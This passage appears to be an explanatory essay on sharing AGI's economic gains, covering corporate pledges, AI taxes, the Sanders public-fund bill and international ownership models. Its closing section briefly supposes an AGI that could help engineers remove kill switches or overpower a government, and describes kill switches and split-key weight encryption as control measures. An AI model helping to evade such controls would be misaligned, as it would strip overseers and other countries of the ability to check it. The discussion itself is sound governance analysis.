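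The cap lasted six years. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, and gave investors ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in May 2025 that the cap made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies.

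Whether the charity gained or lost by the exchange depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose, for illustration, that the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion and that there was no right to extra shares.

| Total paid out to owners over time | Charity's share under the cap | Charity's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
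| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The charity does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse if OpenAI earns an enormous amount. The cap was meant only for the second case, and OpenAI has removed that protection. This may never matter if Altman is right that no single company will dominate, but a promise about an unlikely event is supposed to stay in force while the event still looks unlikely.

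OpenAI could cancel the cap because the people who had made the promise could renegotiate it among themselves. Its investors wanted the change, and the Japanese company SoftBank had made part of a large investment conditional on a restructuring by the end of 2025. The main outside check came from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. They allowed the restructuring after obtaining conditions, including that the foundation keep the power to appoint the company's directors.

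Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI money in its early years and now owns a competitor, tried to enforce its original mission in court. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the restructuring while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it seven months later. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to the public. The case does show that a promise can go unenforced even when someone very rich sues over it, and most of the people OpenAI said it would benefit could not have sued.

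The foundation's directors decide who receives its money. Their first large commitment was $25 billion for health research and protecting society against risks from AI. That could do a lot of good, but nobody outside the foundation has a right to any of the money.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own arrangement in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), shortly before it sold shares to the public. The company commits 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a baseline.

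By November the company had transferred 846.84 million shares to the fund, according to *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). The article gives the baseline as the public offering price. Anthropic (2026) confirmed when the offering closed that this price was $83 a share, so the fund began with about $70 billion of stock.

This is close to the version of the windfall clause in which a company pays in shares as its market value rises. It can work even if the company never reports a profit, because investors can still value such a company very highly. The company also transfers something of value at the start, rather than only after a windfall.

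How much the fund could eventually own depends on what "every 50%" means. If the rises compound, each step multiplies the value by 1.5. A tenfold rise then contains five full steps, since 1.5⁵ is about 7.6 and 1.5⁶ is about 11.4, and the fund would have up to 5% + 5 × 2% = 15%. If each step is instead half of the original baseline, a tenfold rise contains 18 steps, and the fund would have up to 5% + 18 × 2% = 41%.

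| Company's value compared with the baseline | Fund's largest share if rises compound | Fund's largest share with fixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 7% | 9% |
| 5 times | 11% | 21% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |
| 25 times | 19% | 101% |

Anthropic's announcement doesn't settle which reading is right. But fixed steps are hard to believe unless the rules also include an upper limit, because in the last row they would give the fund more than 100% of the company. If the rises compound, the fund would own less than a fifth of Anthropic when the company was worth 25 times its value at the offering.

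Every figure above 5% also depends on the board. The announcement leaves the decision to the directors, so they would break no promise by adding nothing. They would have to decide when each 2% was worth the most. At ten times the offering price, 2% would be worth roughly $300 billion.

The fund's legal form raises a similar question about the original 5%. An ordinary American charity must use its assets for charitable purposes, and state officials can take it to court if it doesn't. Anthropic made the fund a limited liability company that it wholly owns, so that it could switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups, including workers whose jobs AI disrupts. That is a sensible reason, but a company normally controls what it wholly owns. Until the shares or the money leave the fund, Anthropic could presumably change its plans,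 unless the fund's rules prevent it.

Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's stock for lobbying or political donations. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not yet disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Anthropic promised further details in the coming months, according to KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. Those details matter more than the percentages. The fund would be much harder to cancel if independent trustees controlled the shares under a rule that Anthropic could not repeal.

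### The founders' pledges

KSL reports that the fund and earlier pledges together would dedicate about 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes. Most of this probably comes from the founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity. If each of the seven owns about 2% of the company, as Dario Amodei reportedly does, their pledges amount to about 11% of its shares. Employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches some of their donations.

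O'Keefe and colleagues describe two models for a promise to give. Billionaires who join the Giving Pledge promise to donate more than half of their wealth, but nobody can enforce the promise. Technology entrepreneurs who join the Founders Pledge make a binding commitment to donate a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. A public statement of intent like the one from Anthropic's founders is closer to the Giving Pledge. Unless the founders have signed something stronger, each of them could delay or give less, and no particular charity would have an obvious claim to the money.

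The founders may well keep their word, and a public promise of this size would be embarrassing to break. But they would still choose the recipients, so someone excluded from AGI's benefits would gain from the promise only if the founders' causes included their needs.

### Can trustees hold a company to its purpose?

If promises about money are easy to change, a company could instead give outsiders some control over the people who might change them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most developed attempt at this.

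*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trustees elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, while the founders' special share is enough to decide the other three. The trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board. The board decides whether to add shares to the Public Benefit Fund, so the four directors elected by the trustees could outvote the other three and add them.

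The trust therefore gives Anthropic's promises some protection that OpenAI's cap lacked, but the founders and employees together may be able to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders hold Class E stock, which has no claim on profits and carries votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. A governance body might be the right kind for sharing benefits, but nothing obliges the trustees to put wide sharing ahead of their other aims.

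Enforcement depends mostly on insiders. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). But under Delaware law only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over that balance, so people without stock who thought Anthropic was keeping AGI's benefits from humanity would have no case.

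Ben & Jerry's is an older example of what can happen when the guardians of a mission cost a company money. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Boycotts followed, after which Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over several months, according to Fortune (2026). Unilever later removed the brand's chief executive after a dispute over politics, and one of the founders, Jerry Greenfield, resigned. Unilever then spun off its ice cream businesses, so the board's decisions could no longer cost it money.

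Anthropic couldn't escape its trust in quite the same way, because the trustees elect most of the board of the whole company, not of a single brand. But the dispute at Ben & Jerry's concerned a small part of Unilever's sales. If trustees told the owners of AGI to give up trillions of dollars, the owners would have much more reason to look for a way around them.

A company's promise to share is probably hardest to undo once it has given the shares away. Google said before its 2004 public offering that it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to philanthropy, and it followed through the next year. OpenAI's investors got rid of the profit cap, but they had to leave the foundation with a large block of stock, which it now owns. If Anthropic moved its fund's shares to an independent charity, later directors couldn't take them back just because AGI had made them more valuable. Anthropic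 would lose the flexibility it wanted, but a binding promise is valuable mostly because it limits what the company can do later.

Even the best promise to share binds only the company that makes it. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation and gave up that status in 2024 without announcing it, while Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. A company that expects to build AGI first and doesn't care about its reputation has little reason to make such a promise. The companies that do promise may not build AGI first, and only a government could make the others share.

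## Could public or worldwide ownership spread the benefits?

A government can make a company share its gains from AGI whether or not the company has promised to. It can tax what the company earns, sells or uses, or it can take a stake in the company and hold the shares for the public. Bostrom prefers to let people and governments worldwide buy shares, so that many already own some when somebody builds AGI.

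### What should a government tax?

Rich countries raise much of their revenue from taxes on wages and a good part of the rest from taxes on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI could erode both. As AI replaces workers, wage taxes bring in less, but people still buy things, so governments can rely more on consumption taxes. Later, AGI systems might produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources, for instance on chips and power stations for more AGI. Taxes on what people consume may then raise too little. Such taxes would barely affect the imaginary company's owners if they reinvested nearly all their profits in the company.

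Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing AGI at that point as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. Suppose the world's AGI systems are worth 100 and would grow by 20% a year untaxed. A yearly tax of 10% of their value raises 10 in the first year, while a tax of 2% raises only 2. But the systems grow by 18% a year under the lower tax and 10% under the higher one, so after about 23 years the lower tax raises more money each year. The best rate therefore depends on how strongly people prefer money now to money later, and someone living on $3 a day has good reason to want the higher tax because it raises more at first.

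For the near term, Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026) recommends distinguishing final services from productive capital. A chatbot that someone uses for fun is a final service. The computing power a laboratory uses to design a drug is productive capital, and taxing it makes the drug more expensive to develop. In the earlier pricing example, a single seller with costs of 20 per unit charges 60 and sells 40 units. If the government taxes computing power by 20 per unit, the seller's most profitable price rises to 70 and it sells only 30 units, so the tax raises 600. The government could raise the same amount by taking 37.5% of the seller's profit. The price would then stay at 60, because the price that maximizes the seller's profit also maximizes the 62.5% it keeps.

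| | Price | Buyers gain | Seller keeps | Public receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 60 | 800 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Tax of 20 per unit of computing | 70 | 450 | 900 | 600 |
| Tax of 37.5% on profit | 60 | 800 | 1,000 | 600 |

The tax on computing leaves both the buyers and the seller worse off than the profit tax does. *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), a paper about South Korea from the technology think tank ITIF, makes a similar point about growth, arguing that taxing computing power "makes no more sense than taxing tractors" would have during the agricultural revolution.

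But the example makes the profit tax look better than it is, because it assumes that the government can see the profit. A company can avoid reporting a profit by reinvesting everything, as it could under the windfall clause, but chips and electricity are hard to hide. A tax on tokens sold to the public would also raise little from the imaginary company, which uses its best system in-house. A tax on computing power would cover that system, so it might be worth having despite the waste.

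AI companies and their leaders have suggested taxes too. OpenAI has proposed a levy on companies that cut costs by replacing people with machines, according to *OpenAI unveils new deal blueprint for superintelligence*. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments could pay everyone a basic income out of taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. Capital gains taxes are usually due only when an owner sells, so a founder whose shares rise from $1 billion to $100 billion can keep them, borrow against them for living expenses, and owe no tax on the gain.

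### The Sanders bill

A government that owned 37.5% of the seller in the example would be entitled to the same 600 that the profit tax raised. Shares can also be worth a great deal even when the company has no profits, and they usually carry votes.

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the American public half of the country's large AI companies. It covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other hardware, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Each company would pay a tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more and give them to a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. The company would lose no cash, but a shareholder who owned 10% of it before the tax would own 5% afterwards.

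Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI work. This rule might hinder the imaginary company more than losing half its shares would, because it earns much of its money by using AGI to compete in other industries. The AI business would have to separate from the drug business and sell it access to the AGI. The same people could still own shares in both and might want a low price for that access, but the public's representatives would have a reason to object.

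The fund could pay out 5% of its market value each year, for direct payments to Americans and for services such as health care and housing. The payments would start at more than $1,000 a person, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. That fits the fund's estimated value of $7 trillion, since 5% of it is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States.

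The source of the $350 billion in cash is less clear. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell its shares. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividend per share. That is about as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on capital projects this year. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly been losing money. The fund could choose to sell some shares each year, but that would shrink the public's stake.

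### Smaller stakes and vaguer plans

The Trump administration has discussed a voluntary version. In early June, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that President Trump would meet AI companies about giving Americans shares in them, and that no legal mechanism for this existed. Trump had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM. The headline of Hale's report (2026) gives the president's case for the idea as "It would make 'em rich". Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution means giving people assets that earn income, so that the government has less to redistribute later.

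Fortune reported in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) that some people in the industry expected the companies to donate between 1% and 5% of their shares. If the companies covered by the Sanders bill are worth $14 trillion, those shares would be worth $140 billion to $700 billion. Paying out 5% of that value each year would give each American about $20 to $100 a year.

The donated shares would go into what OpenAI calls a Public Wealth Fund. OpenAI proposed one in April so that every citizen could gain from AI's growth, whether or not they have money to invest. The web page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Tech Policy Press, in *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial*, dismisses the paper as marketing presented as policy. That criticism is fair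 for parts of the paper, such as a plan to help workers use AI to start companies. The wealth fund is a real policy idea, though the proposal doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

Amodei's essay is similarly brief on ownership. It mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone some investments of their own. The accompanying policy framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and equity-sharing as options if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, though Anthropic says it is "less certain about the right answers here".

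These proposals had made little progress by the summer. The Sanders bill had no number when its text came out, and Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to become law under Republicans. It had evidently not taken effect when Anthropic went public in November, since the founders' special share still carried 50.1% of the vote. According to Fortune, the administration would probably need permission from Congress to hold the donated shares. At the end of July, Schena (2026) still wrote that a fund "would require many hard choices". By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to its paper and was choosing recipients for research grants.

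### What Americans think

For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June whether they supported a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock "to a fund owned by the American public". Its report names no outside sponsor. Of the 849 people told that "a Senator" had proposed this, 69% supported it, 21% strongly and 48% somewhat. Newspapers reported in July that 69% of Americans wanted the public to own half of the big AI companies. Among the other 841 people, who were told that the senator was Bernie Sanders, support was 64%. The margin of error is about four points for each half of the sample, so the difference could be chance.

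The support is probably less firm than the headline suggests. The question mentioned no costs, and respondents couldn't answer "don't know". When the same people were asked about a dispute over the safety of an Anthropic model and could say they weren't familiar enough with it, 56% did. But sharing the money is popular, whatever people think of the 50%. JUST Capital asked a different question and got a similar result, with 65% of Americans saying everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate.

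### Would a public stake put investors off?

*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists property rights and lower investment among the main objections. A surprise tax on existing shares can't discourage past investments. But the Sanders bill would also apply to every new company that reached $200 million in AI receipts, so investors in a promising start-up would expect to lose half of the company.

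It would also make raising money expensive for companies that had already paid. Whenever they issued new shares, they would have to give the fund an equal number free. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, with half belonging to the fund and half to private owners. It sells $10 billion of new shares and spends the money on a data centre worth what it cost, so the company is worth $110 billion. The fund owns half of that, or $55 billion. The new investors' shares are worth the $10 billion they paid, which leaves the old private owners with $45 billion, down from $50 billion. They break even only if spending the $10 billion raises the company's value by $20 billion.

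The company could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting its profits, since neither involves new shares. But young AI companies have few profits to reinvest, and they pay staff partly in stock, which the bill would also tax. Congress could remove much of the problem by dropping the charge on later share issues and letting the fund's percentage fall over time.

Supporters have two answers to the concern that public ownership would discourage investment. First, investors who hope to multiply their money a hundredfold may still invest for a fiftyfold return. Second, some people would welcome slower investment. Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to slow it down", and anyone who thinks developers are racing too fast to be safe might agree. The second answer won't persuade people who want AGI's medicines soon or who fear that a less scrupulous country would take the lead.

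### Falling shares and conflicting duties

Payments from a public fund can fall. Alaska's oil fund, a model for the Sanders bill, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 but $1,000 in 2025. If AI shares fell by 85%, as Cisco's did after 2000, a $1,000 payment based on their value would drop to $150. Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear the losses, because the government would have paid nothing for its shares. This is true of the government's budget, but families that had come to depend on the payments would still lose income.

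A better reply is that the payments would tend to be large when people needed them. If AI disappoints, shares in AI companies fall, but people keep their jobs. If AI replaces most workers and makes its owners rich, the fund grows too. The payments would be too small only if AI took people's jobs while competition kept AI companies' profits low. The government would then have to tax something else to support them.

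A government that owns half of an industry also has a reason to regulate it lightly. If a new safety rule cut the value of AI companies by $1 trillion, the fund would lose $500 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each American would receive about $73 less a year. The government already has some interest in the industry's profits because it taxes them, but voters would notice a smaller cheque more readily than a fall in tax revenue.

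The bill tries to address this by having an independent commission manage the fund. Its seven members would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment as well as the fund's solvency. The directors they placed on company boards could put those goals ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. Commission members couldn't own shares in AI companies, or work for one for five years after leaving the commission.

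The bill's safeguard for competition might prevent the commission from slowing AI development for safety. The commission would own half of every leading AI company, which could tempt it to stop them from competing, so the bill forbids it from using its votes in a way that coordinates rivals' competitive conduct. But if the commission thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, it would make sense to vote for a slowdown at all of the companies at once, and a court might regard that as forbidden coordination.

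### Moving the power to Washington

The public's half would come with half the votes, because the new shares would have to match a company's existing share classes in proportion. Taken literally, this rule would require Anthropic to create a copy of its founders' special share and give it to the fund. The founders could then no longer outvote everyone else. The commission could block any decision that needed a majority, and could usually pass its own proposals if even a few private shareholders agreed with it or didn't vote.

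That would break up the control of a small group of founders, but it would give a great deal of power to a seven-member commission. The president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. Minority party leaders would not draw up lists, though the party's senior committee members would have to be consulted on some. At most four members could belong to one party. The president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

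These rules are stricter than anything that now restrains a founder, but they are ordinary law, which a later Congress could change, and the commission would be inside the Treasury. A president with a compliant Congress could therefore gain half the votes in every major AI company at once, whereas today a faction would have to win over several separate groups of founders.

A fund without voting rights would avoid this, but it would share only the income from AGI, without changing who controls it. The government could also control AI companies without owning them. Bostrom points out that American defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin are private, yet the government has enormous influence over them as their main customer and regulator.

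### What about everybody else?

The Sanders bill's findings call AI a product of "humanity's collective intelligence" and state that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity". But the bill would pay only Americans, who are about 4% of humanity. A Kenyan novelist whose books helped train a model would get nothing from the bill, the Trump administration's plan or OpenAI's fund for citizens.

Bostrom's open global investment model starts from these excluded people. It has five elements:

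- One or more companies develop AGI and encourage people all over the world to buy their shares.
- The companies and their host government reduce the risk that anyone will seize the shares or the business.
- The companies adopt stronger internal governance than large companies normally have.
- They work within rules for responsible AI that the government sets, perhaps in partnership with it.
- Countries add whatever international agreements are desirable and feasible.

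Bostrom thinks the present situation roughly approximates this kind of ownership. Alphabet and Meta already sell shares to the public, and Anthropic has started to since the paper appeared in 2025.

The model comes in two versions. In OGI-N, several companies compete, which passes some of the gains to customers. In OGI-1, the host government picks a single "AGI Corp", subsidizes it, limits its rivals' access to chips, and lets it buy them. Bostrom doesn't favor either version. A single company could pause for safety work without losing its lead, but the government would have deliberately created a monopoly that could keep AGI's benefits for itself. Only the company's broad ownership and the government's rules would stop a small group from keeping those benefits.

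Foreign governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom hopes that a rival such as China would then have less reason to race. Suppose AGI is worth 100, and a rival that races has a 30% chance of getting it first. Without shares, racing is worth 30 to the rival and not racing is worth nothing. If the rival owns 20% of the leading company, not racing is worth 20. Racing is worth 44, because the rival has a 30% chance of getting 100 and a 70% chance of getting 20. The shares reduce its gain from racing from 30 to 24, but it is still better off racing.

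The shares matter more if racing is dangerous. If a race might end in a disaster that leaves the rival with nothing, a rival without shares has nothing to lose and races whatever the odds, but one with shares stops once the chance of disaster exceeds about 55%. This fits Bostrom's view that shareholding might reduce rivals' urgency a little, and could be enough to stop them racing if everyone could see that racing was extremely dangerous.

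### Who would own the shares?

People can buy shares only if they have savings. Someone who lives on $3 a day and saves 1% of it for a year has $11 to invest. If the shares rise a hundredfold, that $11 becomes $1,100, or about a year's income, while someone else's $100,000 investment becomes $10 million.

Bostrom admits the inequity but asks what the realistic alternative is. He compares the models by their Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. An American national project would have a coefficient of 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because nobody else would have any. Worldwide shareholding is therefore slightly less unequal by this measure.

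The comparison is correct, but the difference matters little to most of the world's poor. A coefficient of 0.9 means that most people in the world own almost nothing, so a typical Nigerian would get almost as little from open shareholding as from an American project. A poor American would do much worse under open shareholding than under an American project. Well-off people in other countries would gain the most from the change.

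Bostrom responds that governments would tax the profits and dividends, including dividends that foreign shareholders received in their own countries. He adds that charities, pension funds or a body under the United Nations could buy shares for people who can't afford them. At the Sanders estimate of $14 trillion for the industry, a 5% stake would cost $700 billion, or about $88 for each person in the world. That is a lot to raise voluntarily, but the same stake would cost far more after somebody had built AGI.

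He also raises the possibility that a winner's cheap generosity would make shares for the poor unnecessary, but he doesn't rely on it.

### Would shareholders have a say?

Shareholders may have little control over a company. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each and the founders' Class C shares carry 1,000. If 1% of the shares were Class C and the rest Class A, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Anthropic's public shareholders are in a similar position, so people abroad who buy its shares get a claim on income from AI but no real control over it.

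Owning shares in an AI company may not give people in other countries access to its AI. Bostrom expects that the host government might restrict sales of the best AI for national security reasons. A hospital in Kenya could then own shares in a company that wasn't allowed to supply it.

Even where every share has one vote, most people leave the voting to fund managers. Bostrom compares this to electing politicians to make decisions on people's behalf. The comparison is generous, because voters can remove a politician they dislike, while few savers even know how their fund voted. Citizens also get one vote each, however poor they are, while shareholders get more votes if they own more shares.

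Other governments would have more influence than small shareholders. They could bar the company from operating in their countries unless it obeyed their laws and, as a last resort, could seize any data centres it had there.

### Would the host country let foreigners keep their shares?

If AGI Corp became as profitable as its investors hoped, its own government would be tempted to take it over. The company would be unpopular if people blamed it for job losses, and it would have few employees to defend it. Foreign shareholders' stakes would be especially easy to seize.

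Bostrom proposes several defences against nationalisation and punitive taxes. The government could promise in law and by treaty not to impose them. The company could hold some of its patents and model weights abroad. Politicians and business leaders would own shares, which would give them a personal reason to protect everyone's. Oil and mining companies use similar methods in unstable countries, for instance by bringing in prominent local families as co-investors.

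The most unusual defence is a kill switch. Suppose nine countries each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the company's data centres in the United States. The data centres would run only while messages kept arriving from at least four countries, so it would take six countries withholding their messages to shut them down. If the American government seized the company, the other countries could stop the data centres from running.

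Some of these defences would also protect the company from people with a good claim on it. A promise not to impose punitive taxes would rule out the Sanders bill, or at least give every foreign investor grounds to object to it. Powerful shareholders would have the same reason to oppose an ordinary tax that funded a basic income as they would to oppose confiscation. Worldwide shareholding and a large public stake therefore partly conflict, although a government could combine them by taking a fixed share at the start and promising to take no more.

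### Manhattan, CERN or Intelsat?

Most alternatives to Bostrom's model would have governments own the AGI project directly. Their supporters name them after earlier projects such as CERN, the European physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, and Intelsat, which began as a group of governments that built a worldwide satellite network. Each country's vote in Intelsat was roughly in proportion to how much it invested in the network and used it.

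| Model | Who owns the project | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | Its taxpayers | Leaves out other countries and works in secret |
| CERN | Several governments jointly | Their taxpayers | Slow to set up and hard to protect from spies |
| Intelsat | Governments, according to investment | Mostly governments | Needs a treaty, and rivals may build their own |
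| Open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | Mostly private investors | Leaves out people without savings |

Bostrom thinks open global investment could be set up quickly. It uses existing company law and property rights, needs little public money, and would suit today's AI companies much better than nationalisation. An international AGI project modelled on CERN would be fairer to other countries than a national one modelled on the Manhattan Project, but its secrets would be hard to keep with staff from all over the world, a problem with no equivalent at CERN itself.

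An Intelsat for AGI is closer to Bostrom's model because its members would expect a return on their investment. Other countries might also find it more dignified than buying into an American company, and might escape American tax on their share of the profits. But Intelsat never had a monopoly, since the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival called Intersputnik. None of the four models would by itself prevent a competing AGI project.

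These advantages are mostly about what powerful people would accept. That is a sensible test for a plan that has to start soon, but it favours plans closest to the present arrangement. Bostrom presents the model as a system for the years before superintelligence, not as a permanent one.

### Forethought's international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes the Intelsat idea much more specific. It is a work-in-progress note whose author expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Members would stop training leading models for AI research outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the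 work.

The United States would have 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that agreed not to train leading models, would share another 10%. Investors, including companies and individuals, could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would vote.

Unlike Bostrom's model, this gives something to people who have no savings and whose governments have no money to invest. Half of the 10% would be split equally between countries and half according to population. If the project paid out $5 trillion in profits in a year and every country was in good standing, the half based on population would come to about $31 a person. The other half would give each of some 195 countries about $1.3 billion, which is more than $100,000 for every inhabitant of Tuvalu and less than $1 for every Indian. The total of $500 billion is close to what the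 windfall clause would yield on the same profit, but countries would own their shares from the start and wouldn't have to wait for profits to pass a threshold.

Forethought wants the United States to decide routine matters alone, since it doubts the country would join otherwise. Major decisions, such as what values to train the AGI to follow or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition may matter more. If companies and individuals bought all the 23% and their equity didn't count in the vote, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or just over two-thirds, but it would still need five of the other eight founders to agree.

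The note concedes that this is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends the plan as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from making every decision. Forethought expects a joint project to leave more time for safety work than regulated private companies would, because the project would have few serious competitors. It also expects the project to bring more bureaucracy, less innovation and a greater risk that somebody abuses the concentrated power. Forethought supports the project tentatively.

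Cost may be the largest practical obstacle. On present trends, Forethought expects the biggest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and it wants the project's runs to be three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Bostrom's private investors might find that much money more easily than nine governments could.

### What if the winner could ignore the law?

Taxes and shares are worth something only while somebody can enforce them. The Sanders bill has serious rules against evasion. A company that handed over too few shares would owe enough to bring the fund's stake to 60% instead of 50%. One that moved abroad would usually still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. A company that fears the courts would probably comply, but one whose AGI could shut down the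 government's computers, or build a better army than the government's, might refuse.

Public directors might help, since they would be entitled to know what the company was building and could warn the government while the company's lead was still small. But they would depend on honest information. In the fictional Apex scenario, the company kept control of the council meant to supervise it by deciding what the other members saw. Foreign shareholders would be in an even weaker position, with no seat on the board and only an American court to turn to.

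If the host government were the winner, the Sanders fund would offer outsiders no protection, and the fund's commission would be only as independent as the government allowed. A treaty would protect them little better unless the other countries could enforce it.

Kill switches are meant to provide such a means. Forethought proposes another, which is to encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. Neither measure needs a judge, but a model has to be unlocked to run, and whoever controls a data centre might find a way to copy it. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. Engineers could also try to remove the switches, perhaps with the AGI's help, and the other countries would have to notice in time.

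These measures would therefore have to be in place and tested before the project had an AGI that could defeat them. Other countries have some power to insist on that now. Forethought notes that they could threaten to withhold the lithography machines that advanced chip factories need, or to keep their citizens from working on American projects. A leader whose AGI could design and build its own chip factories would have much less to fear from either threat.
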